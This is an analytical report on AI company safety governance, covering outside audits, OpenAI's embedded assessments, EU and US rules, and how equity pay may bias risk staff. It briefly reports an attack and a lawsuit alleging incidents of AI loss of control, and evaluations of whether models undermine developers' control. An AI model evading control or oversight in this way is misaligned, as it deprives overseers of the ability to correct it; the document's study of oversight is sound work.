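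Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible commitments may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, since the company's leaders could act on a problem that a fixed rule might not have covered. But some companies measure risk against what their competitors do, which could let the whole industry gradually lower its standards. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Unless companies publish each change and the reason for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something new or just made its rules easier to meet.

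## The case for outside checks, and what laws and pledges now require

People who favour outside checks doubt that safety researchers employed by a company can withstand pressure, whether they work alongside the developers or apart from them, because the chief executive can overrule or dismiss them. Outsiders have other employers and can tell the public what they find.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 strengthened this view. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, on which Mikita Balesni had also worked. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during safety work with outsiders. In *OpenAI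 cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the dismissals as evidence against self-policing, though they don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for an unwelcome finding. They also expose a gap in the case for independent internal functions, because that model mostly protects the head of each function. A rule that only the board can remove the chief audit executive would not have covered these three researchers, who wrote to the board's safety committee after they had lost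 their jobs.

### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside checks. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need access to a great deal of confidential material.

Greater openness alone would not be enough, in their view. A company has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how it protects its model weights, and most readers couldn't interpret the details anyway. Accountants solve a similar problem by examining private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can rely on.

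The audits would cover misuse of models, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The Hugging Face attack, six months after the proposal, showed why this company-wide scope matters, since the models involved were in a closed test environment at the time.

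Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so ruling out such deception is still a research goal.

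The plan has several safeguards for auditors' independence:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- A non-profit body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The model for it is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States.

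Brundage and colleagues also want an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Its board would receive the full text, and the public might get a redacted version.

Each finding would expire when the facts behind it changed. In the earlier cyber evaluation example, an audit of the tested model would have expired once the product team trained it for two more weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour much the same mix of periodic, event-driven and automated checks as Gomez and colleagues.

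Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. The shortage of skilled auditors is also an obstacle to the plan, and its proponents warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

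| Group | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers one run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
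| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch problems such as deception | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has only six weeks, starting in early December. Its terms, published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, show how far OpenAI has given up the four powers that a company can use against a checker.

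- **Appointment:** OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Pay:** Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace.
- **Resources:** Transluce can see the written reasoning of a handful of models, selected tests, many records of past runs and the safety case documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.
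- **Reporting:** Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including those on internal models that the public won't see.

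Apollo's publication terms also bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In return, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refused to confirm something and how any cuts affected its conclusions. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

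Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

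The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The published terms are still useful, because readers can see what OpenAI withheld and give the findings less weight accordingly. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

A more serious limit is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR might find misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, but none of the outsiders has the job of checking whether the company skipped a required test or softened a memo before a release. Transluce may get closer to this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

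### What outsiders still need from insiders

Outsiders usually see less than employees. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. An internal auditor could have stayed for months and read more of the records herself.

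AI companies usually choose their outside assessors and often pay them. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can change what auditors report. Financial ties can also arise without an assessment fee. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a financial auditor whose client had just tried to buy it would face questions about its independence.

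An unpaid assessor may still want the company to invite it back. Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment of OpenAI next year with broader access, though the details aren't final. Its published independence policy and its right to describe OpenAI's refusals reduce the risk that it will go easy on the company, but OpenAI can still decline to continue. The claim that outsiders can't be dismissed is therefore too strong for those who work at a company's invitation. Their advantage over employees is that they can say publicly that something went wrong, but this freedom doesn't extend to OpenAI's internal models.

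Outside assessors also need capable people inside the company to find the right records, explain what they mean and notice when a request has gone to the wrong team. Korbak did this kind of work for METR. After the assessors leave, someone has to check that managers have fixed the problems. Transluce's six weeks end in January, so if OpenAI promises to repair a faulty test by March, an internal auditor could check in April, but Transluce might not be there.

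This supports Schuett's view that outside and internal auditors should work together. It also means a company can't make up for a weak internal function by inviting more outsiders, because those outsiders may have to rely on the same frightened or poorly informed employees as the board does.

### The EU Code and the state laws

A law can give outsiders access that a company cannot withdraw. So far, though, most rules for frontier developers deal with published policies and internal responsibilities.

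The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the most specific about internal roles. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and includes a commitment on allocating responsibility that closely resembles the three lines model. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

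The Code describes one way to do this. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees the process, and executives own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A chief audit executive or someone similar provides assurance to the board, with help from an internal audit function and, where appropriate, outsiders.

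Under the Code, signatories should also promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to give an unbiased view. But the Code doesn't specify those incentives. A company could read it as a reason to stop paying risk staff in equity, or decide that a bonus for careful work was enough.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves more to the company. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, how they use third parties to do so, and what internal governance they have. They don't have to create an internal audit function or hire an outside auditor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the California law and the EU Code. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar to California's law.

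SB 53 gives some protection to risk staff. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share them with officers and directors at least quarterly. Unlike the channel that listed companies must have for accounting complaints, this one covers an engineer who has found a catastrophic risk in a model. But an employee who shared the same concern with an outside evaluator might not be protected from retaliation, because the law doesn't list evaluators among the permitted recipients.

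Some states are moving towards outside checks. Illinois now requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm adds that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

State officials can also act as an outside check that the company doesn't choose, though a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the incidents it concerns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

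### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes up a single page apart from the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

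1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
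3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls, receives their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

This is close to what advocates of independent functions want, with an outside auditor added. But the layers don't match the three lines exactly, because the internal team in the second layer resembles internal audit, and no layer clearly provides for a risk function that challenges managers before they decide on a release. If the internal team also repaired faulty controls, it would conflict with the IIA's rule against auditors vouching for their own work.

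In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord does not define who may act as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. For example, one could hire the firm that helped design its controls and give it a narrow question to answer. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem she describes is real. Kumari also notes in *US AI accord* that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

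The four layers leave similar gaps inside the company. They include no rule on how to pay the internal team or who can remove its head. A company could let its head of research set the team head's bonus and still nominally have an internal team. The layers also don't define what makes the board committee independent or specify whether it must be new. A listed company could presumably give the work to its existing audit committee, whereas US rules require the largest banks to have a risk committee.

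The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the measures will become law over time. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually fill some of the gaps. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

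OpenAI says its embedded assessments support the accord's promise of independent assessments of the company's safety controls. These assessments cover part of the third layer, since the four groups will examine monitoring, safeguards and tests within narrow limits. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, so the fourth layer may have required little change. Anthropic pledged to use embedded evaluators before the accord, so its pledge is weak evidence that the accord changed the company's conduct.

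The EU Code, SB 53 and the accord differ most in how closely they specify internal roles.

| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk function | An executive outside research and product development supports and monitors risk management | Company publishes how it manages catastrophic risks; risk staff have protection from retaliation | Internal controls, with no separate role for staff who challenge decisions |
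| Internal audit | Internal assurance, for example from a chief audit executive | No specific duty | An internal team checks that controls work |
| Outside checks | External assurance where appropriate | Company describes its use of third parties | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Board | A committee or similar body oversees risk management | Directors receive staff safety reports every quarter | An independent committee oversees the controls and receives audit reports |
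| Pay | Incentives should encourage unbiased assessment | No rule | No rule in the four layers |

A company could satisfy all three while paying its risk staff mostly in shares, provided it could argue that the shares didn't bias them. It could also send warnings about models to the committee that reviews its accounts.

### Four questions that divide the three views

The first disagreement is about pay. Advocates of separate functions worry that equity gives risk staff a reason to approve a launch. Supporters of integration have less reason to pay safety researchers differently from the colleagues they work beside. Those who rely on outside assessors face the same problem when a company pays the assessors or might hire them again.

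People who want the board to control a risk chief's job care most about reporting lines. Supporters of integration would rather keep the risk chief close to the head of research. An outside assessor can avoid the problem of reporting lines only if its agreement lets it report to the board or the public without the company's permission.

All three views involve a board committee, but they differ on how much it has to do. If executives make the decisions and the committee only oversees them, an existing audit committee might be enough. A committee that receives regular reports from a risk chief, an audit chief and several outside assessors needs far more time and technical knowledge, which strengthens the case for a separate risk committee.

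Finally, directors may have ties to management. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and an internal auditor can take one to her own board, but this helps little if the directors defer to the chief executive. The case for integration also depends on independent directors, because someone must be able to overrule the executive who makes the decision.

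## Whether pay tied to company value biases the people who check risk

A risk officer who owns shares in her company loses money when her warning delays a launch. She also loses money if the company releases a dangerous model and its share price collapses. Which expected loss is larger depends on how likely the danger is, how badly it would hurt the company and whether she would still own the shares when it did.

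### The payoff calculation

Suppose a risk officer owns equity worth E and has found a problem with a new model. If she reports it, the company delays the launch and its value falls by a fraction d, so she loses d × E. If she stays silent, the problem has a probability p of causing an incident that destroys a fraction L of the company's value, so her expected loss is p × L × E.

Counting only her equity, she is better off silent when d × E is greater than p × L × E. E is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves a simple condition:

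d > p × L

Suppose E = $5 million, d = 2% and L = 100%, meaning that an incident would wipe out the company. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Chance of an incident if she stays silent | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better for her equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100,000 | $25,000 | Silence |
| 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 | No difference |
| 5% | $100,000 | $250,000 | Reporting |

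Equity can give someone who checks risk a reason to report a problem that might well ruin the company, but also a reason to keep quiet about one that probably won't. Dangers that are unlikely in any one release can still add up. If ten releases each carry a 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 5%, yet the person checking them has a financial reason to keep quiet each time.

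Because E cancels out, giving her more shares doesn't change which choice is better for her, only how much she gains by making it. At a 0.5% chance of an incident, she saves $75,000 by staying silent if she owns $5 million of equity, and $750 if she owns $50,000. Many people would give up $750 to be honest, but fewer would give up $75,000.

Harm to people outside the company doesn't enter the calculation. Suppose the problem would help criminals shut down hospitals, but investors expect the company to escape most of the blame, so its value would fall by only 1%. Reporting costs 2%, so she is better off staying silent even if the attack is certain. L also can't exceed 100%, so her shares would lose no more in a catastrophe that killed thousands than in an ordinary bankruptcy.

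The calculation assumes that a report prevents the incident. If managers might ignore her, and reporting only reduced the chance of an incident from 5% to 4%, it would cost her $100,000 to avoid about $50,000 in expected losses.

This calculation also assumes that she keeps her shares. If she expects to sell 80% of them before any incident, her expected loss from a 5% chance of ruin is only $50,000, and reporting pays only when the chance of ruin is above 10%, rather than 2%. An employee who can sell soon therefore has less to lose from a problem that will take years to emerge.

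Her career may matter more than her shares. At a 5% chance of an incident, her equity alone makes reporting worth $150,000 more to her than silence. If reporting would also cost her a promotion worth $200,000, she is $50,000 better off staying silent. But if people later learned that she had hidden the problem, she might lose $2 million in future earnings. A 5% chance of that loss adds $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, so she is $50,000 better off reporting.

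All of this assumes she knows p, although estimating it is her job. If the true chance is 5% and she persuades herself that it is 1%, she can keep quiet, protect the value of her shares and sincerely believe she has done nothing wrong.

### How AI companies pay their staff

Anthropic's pay is unusually well documented because the company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It gives staff restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once certain conditions are met. Most require four years of service and for the public offering to go ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of costs for RSUs and about $3.1 billion for other equity awards. It recorded $2.2 billion in stock-based pay expenses in the first half of 2026, up from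 $286 million a year earlier.

Both conditions give staff more to lose by reporting a problem. An employee who leaves usually forfeits her unvested shares, which are those she has not yet earned. If half of the risk officer's $5 million is unvested, dismissal would cost her $2.5 million. A report that made dismissal four percentage points more likely would cost her an expected $100,000, the same amount she would lose from the fall in the share price.

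The condition that RSUs vest only if the company goes public matters most just before the offering. Suppose an employee who checks risk holds all her equity, worth $5 million, in these RSUs. If her warning has a 5% chance of stopping the offering for good, she loses $250,000 in expectation by giving it. She no longer has this reason to stay silent once the offering is complete.

The value of each share has also risen quickly. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) gives a price of $5.61 in March 2025, adjusted for a later share split, and calculates that the board valued a share at about $71.43 at the end of September 2026. An employee with 100,000 shares would have seen her stake grow from $561,000 to about $7.1 million. A 2% fall in the share price would then have cost her about $143,000, up from about $11,000, even if her job and salary hadn't changed.

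Companies that go public have to disclose what they pay their top executives, but not what they pay the staff who test their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received a package worth $17.96 million in 2025, including $654,167 in salary and about $13.3 million in equity, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received $720,250 and no new equity that year. But in 2024 he had received 14 million options, each giving him the right to buy a share for $1.30. At September's share value, the full grant would be worth about $980 million. Annual pay can therefore be a poor measure of how much someone stands to lose if the share price falls.

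Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, but the company may arrange a tender offer, in which buyers offer a set price for employees' shares. Anthropic arranged one in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. Protos lists the sellers as including Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and her husband, Holden Karnofsky.

A risk officer who finds a serious problem in March and plans to sell shares in an April tender offer has a strong reason to wait until May to report it. After the sale, she has less equity to protect and may find it easier to be frank. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic delayed a warning for this reason.

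#### Donation pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Each also intended to sell $250 million of shares in the IPO, at an assumed price of $74 a share.

Anthropic also matches employee donations. For staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later, it donates one non-voting share for each share they give. Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching shares employees donated in August 2026.

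Planning to donate shares can give someone more reason to protect their price. Suppose the risk officer plans to keep $1 million of her $5 million and donate the other $4 million, which Anthropic would match. A 2% fall in the share price would then cost her $20,000 and her chosen charities $160,000, while a colleague who plans to keep all $5 million would lose $100,000. If she cares about what those charities do, she has more reason than her colleague to stay silent. She might also find silence easier to justify, since most of the money isn't for her. The problem largely disappears once she has donated the shares and the charities have sold them.

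Anthropic has tried to remove financial interests at a higher level than the risk officer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of its directors and whose trustees should be "financially disinterested". The company also plans to give employees a special class of stock with limited votes and no economic rights. That stock adds nothing to the risk officer's payoff, which still depends on the company's value through her RSUs.

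#### OpenAI's exit terms

Employees leaving OpenAI could once lose even their vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew these exit terms in 2024 after they became public.

If refusing to sign such terms could cost the risk officer all her equity, she would have $5 million at stake, instead of the $100,000 she could lose from a fall in the share price. In effect, d would be 100%, so her equity would give her a reason to stay silent unless the company's ruin was certain. She would still face this threat after leaving, when she no longer had a job to lose by speaking. Withdrawing the terms removed the threat, although former employees who still hold shares lose money if their criticism lowers the price.

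### Experiments on internal auditors' pay

Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for dishonesty*, tested how far internal auditors do what pays them best when they report on someone else's work. They recruited 95 auditors at two conferences in Germany and gave each three minutes to find the 10 wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. Each auditor then received the correct answers and another participant's sheet, and reported that person's score.

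For 50 of the auditors, these reports determined everyone's earnings. The researchers marked the other 45 auditors' sheets themselves, so those auditors gained nothing from a false report. Everyone did the task three times under different pay schemes, with a fixed payment of €2 each time. The results below are for the 50 auditors whose reports affected pay.

| Pay scheme | Average reported score compared with the true score | Share of false reports |
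|---|---|---|
| €2 for each of your own points | 2% higher (not statistically significant) | 14% |
| Competition: the winner of each pair gets €4 a point, the loser nothing extra | 22% lower | 26% |
| Team: each member gets €1 for every point the pair scores | 16% higher | 30% |

The team scheme is the closest to company equity, because the auditor earns more when the person under review looks better. Auditors whose reports didn't affect pay did not significantly inflate scores in the team round, which suggests that the money caused the inflation among the others. Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) later reported the same pattern among students.

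Of the 50 auditors, 29 reported truthfully in all three rounds. But in the team round, 11 auditors gave their partner a perfect score when only two of the partners had earned one. Knowing that most auditors are honest is not very reassuring for a company with one chief risk officer, who may be among the dishonest minority.

An auditor whose partner scored six could gain at most €4 by reporting a ten. AI company staff may have thousands of times more at stake, which could make them more willing to distort a result. But the auditors knew that nobody would punish a false report, and the researchers put up partitions so that they felt unobserved. A risk officer who lied about a dangerous model, by contrast, could lose her career. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of pay can bias internal auditors, but it can't show how large the bias would be at an AI company.

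It also tested outright lying about a known score, whereas risk staff usually have to make a judgement, such as whether a model's help with a cyberattack was serious or trivial. In an experiment by Dezoort, Houston and Peters (2001), *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role on External Auditors' Planning*, 76 external auditors planned an audit of a company whose internal auditors received either a fixed salary or incentive pay. For a subjective task, valuing the company's inventory, the external auditors relied less on internal auditors with incentive pay and budgeted more hours for their own work. Incentive pay made no such difference for an objective test of controls.

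This result shows what outsiders believed about insiders, not whether incentive pay had biased anyone. But the external auditors' caution makes sense. An evaluator would struggle to misreport how many hacking tasks a model solved if the logs recorded the number, but could more easily describe a worrying result as an oddity of the test. An AI company that pays its risk staff in shares may therefore have trouble persuading outsiders to trust their judgements, even if those staff are fair.

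The type of incentive also matters. In an experiment in Australia and Malaysia, reported in *The effect of incentive-based compensation on internal auditors' perceptions of objectivity*, Mohd Hanafi @ Omar (2015) found that pay based on the company's performance threatened internal auditors' objectivity more than pay based on their own performance. Balafoutas and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of individual pay to auditors' concern for their job security and long-term careers. Equity in an AI company resembles pay based on company performance, with the further problem that one delayed model can affect the share price.

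However, a survey that hid individual answers, so that internal auditors could safely admit misconduct, found that neither incentive pay nor stock ownership affected their decisions about extending their checks. A sizeable proportion were reluctant to extend them when they should have. The lack of an effect from stock ownership is important for AI companies because the German experiment tested only small cash payments. But according to Balafoutas and colleagues' summary, Schneider (2003) argued that financial rewards do influence whether auditors stay objective, much as they influence managers.

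Incentive pay is common among internal auditors. In a survey of 1,600 internal auditors in North America, about half of the chief audit executives received bonuses based on profit or revenue, according to FM magazine's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014). The survey report concluded that these bonuses had not compromised auditors' objectivity, but it relied on auditors' answers about themselves, and people are poor judges of their own bias.

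### Promotion and pressure from managers

Some companies use internal audit to train future managers. Promising employees spend a few years there and then move to a management job elsewhere in the company. An auditor on this path may soon work for someone whose department she is now auditing, so a harsh report could hurt her chances of promotion.

Almost a third of the German auditors were in such a scheme. Balafoutas and colleagues cite studies that found potential conflicts of interest in it, including Messier and co-authors (2011) and Christ and co-authors (2015), and others that linked it to a loss of objectivity. Like the worry about AI risk staff, these findings concern insiders. An AI company could create the same conflict without a formal scheme if its evaluators hoped to move to the research teams whose models they assess, where the work may carry more prestige.

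The bias may not always favour management. In the competitive round of the German experiment, auditors marked their rivals down. An evaluator competing with a colleague for one senior job could exaggerate the faults in that colleague's work. This would make the company look too cautious about some models and do little to help it find the dangerous ones.

Managers can also apply pressure openly. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) reports on a survey of 494 chief audit executives in North America. More than half said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Removing equity from their pay would not have stopped this. The survey doesn't show how many gave in.

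### Outside auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a study of external auditors. In Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants and kept it for others.

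Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true levels were typically higher. The reform made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants falsely reported as meeting the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution.

The experiment is more convincing than the laboratory studies in one respect, because it involved real auditors doing their normal paid work. But it changed several features of the audit market together, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid. It also provides no direct evidence about equity or employees. It applies most closely to the outside assessors that AI companies choose and pay.

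The false readings just below the limit are also relevant to safety frameworks that use thresholds. In the earlier hacking example, where the threshold is 60%, an evaluator under pressure has a reason to stop testing at 58%. In Gujarat, someone could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A repeated AI evaluation is harder to interpret because the result depends on the tools, time and prompts the evaluator gives the model, and honest testers may disagree about what to provide.

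### Bank chiefs who lost fortunes

Supporters of equity pay might reply that a large enough stake makes people careful. Bank chief executives before the 2008 financial crisis are a test of this, though they took risks rather than checking them.

*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared how banks performed in the crisis with how their CEOs had been paid beforehand. It found some evidence that banks did worse when their CEOs' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and no evidence that they did better. Banks that relied more on options or cash bonuses to pay their CEOs did not do worse.

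In Stulz's (2012) slides, the coefficient linking the dollar value of a chief executive's ownership to the bank's stock return was −0.079, and the coefficient for its return on equity was −0.073, both statistically significant. These are correlations, so they don't show that giving a chief executive more shares made a bank perform worse. For example, chief executives with large stakes may have run banks that already had riskier businesses.

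Many bank chiefs held very large stakes in their own banks. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held equity worth $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million. Bank chiefs didn't reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and they lost huge sums as a result. They probably underestimated the danger badly, since expecting a collapse would have given them a strong financial reason to sell or to take fewer risks.

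Against the view that pay was blameless, *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sets out the hypothesis that pay programmes encouraged excessive risks that benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive who collected large bonuses and sold shares during the good years can lose a great deal in a crash and still have done well overall. His losses alone therefore don't show whether his pay encouraged him to take the risks.

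The banks' experience weakens the argument that equity will make risk staff at AI companies careful. Shares give a risk officer a reason to act on a danger she recognises, but they don't help her recognise it. If she shares the builders' mistaken belief that a model is safe, she will put the probability of harm close to zero, and a larger stake will only increase what she expects to lose by delaying the launch.

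How long she must hold her shares may also matter. Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support* describes an experiment in which 56 corporate audit committee members read about an accounting dispute between managers and an outside auditor. They were more likely to support the auditor when told that their pay included long-term stock options. The participants were directors responding to a hypothetical case, so the result may not apply to employees. But it fits the payoff calculation, since someone who can't sell for years loses more from a hidden problem. An AI company employee who has sold most of her shares in a tender offer would lose far less than Cayne did if a model she had approved later ruined the company.

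## How pay for risk and audit staff can be designed

Banks have the most developed rules on paying people who check risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that bonuses for short-term profit had encouraged bank staff to take too many risks and had strained the controls meant to stop them. Most of the rules they wrote concern staff who take risks, while the rules for staff who check risks are short and leave a lot to each bank.

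### What bank rules forbid and permit

The *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) set the international standard. The Financial Stability Forum, the group of financial authorities that published them, became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that year. The third principle requires pay for financial and risk control staff to be "independent of the business areas they oversee and commensurate with their key role". The head of a trading desk therefore shouldn't influence the bonus of the person who reviews the desk's positions. The principle doesn't limit the size of that bonus, but it does rule out underpaying control staff, because low pay could leave the bank with weaker people and undermine their authority.

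The FSB (2009) turned the principles into standards that September, under which banks should judge risk and compliance staff "principally" on the objectives of their own function. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, which other US bank regulators share, says incentive pay for control staff "should not be based substantially on the financial performance of the business units" they review. The words "principally" and "substantially" leave room for a small link to profit.

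eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a binding US rule, requires bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets to keep their chief risk officer's pay and other incentives "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks taken". The rule forbids pay that would bias the officer but doesn't list any specific forms, so a bank could presumably give its chief risk officer shares if it could defend them to its supervisor. The pay requirement doesn't mention the officer's staff.

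EU law caps bankers' bonuses, so the European Banking Authority (EBA) has had to define fixed pay. Its *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* set criteria for classing every part of a pay package as fixed or variable. The EBA (2021) revised them and clarified some aspects of retention bonuses and severance pay. An AI company that promised its risk staff mainly fixed pay would need a similar definition. For example, it would have to decide how to class a grant of 10,000 shares that vests after four years' service, because the number of shares is fixed but their dollar value can vary widely.

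AI companies couldn't copy the banks' wording unchanged, because it mostly concerns the business unit under review. A large bank has many units, so a risk officer who reviews one of them may have little effect on the bank's total profit. The Federal Reserve therefore thinks that awards based on company-wide results give most employees only a weak reason to take risks, except for senior executives and others who can materially affect the organisation's overall risk. Someone who assesses an AI company's flagship model probably belongs in that group, because the company's value may depend heavily on the model. Paying that person in company shares is close to paying them a bonus for launching the model.

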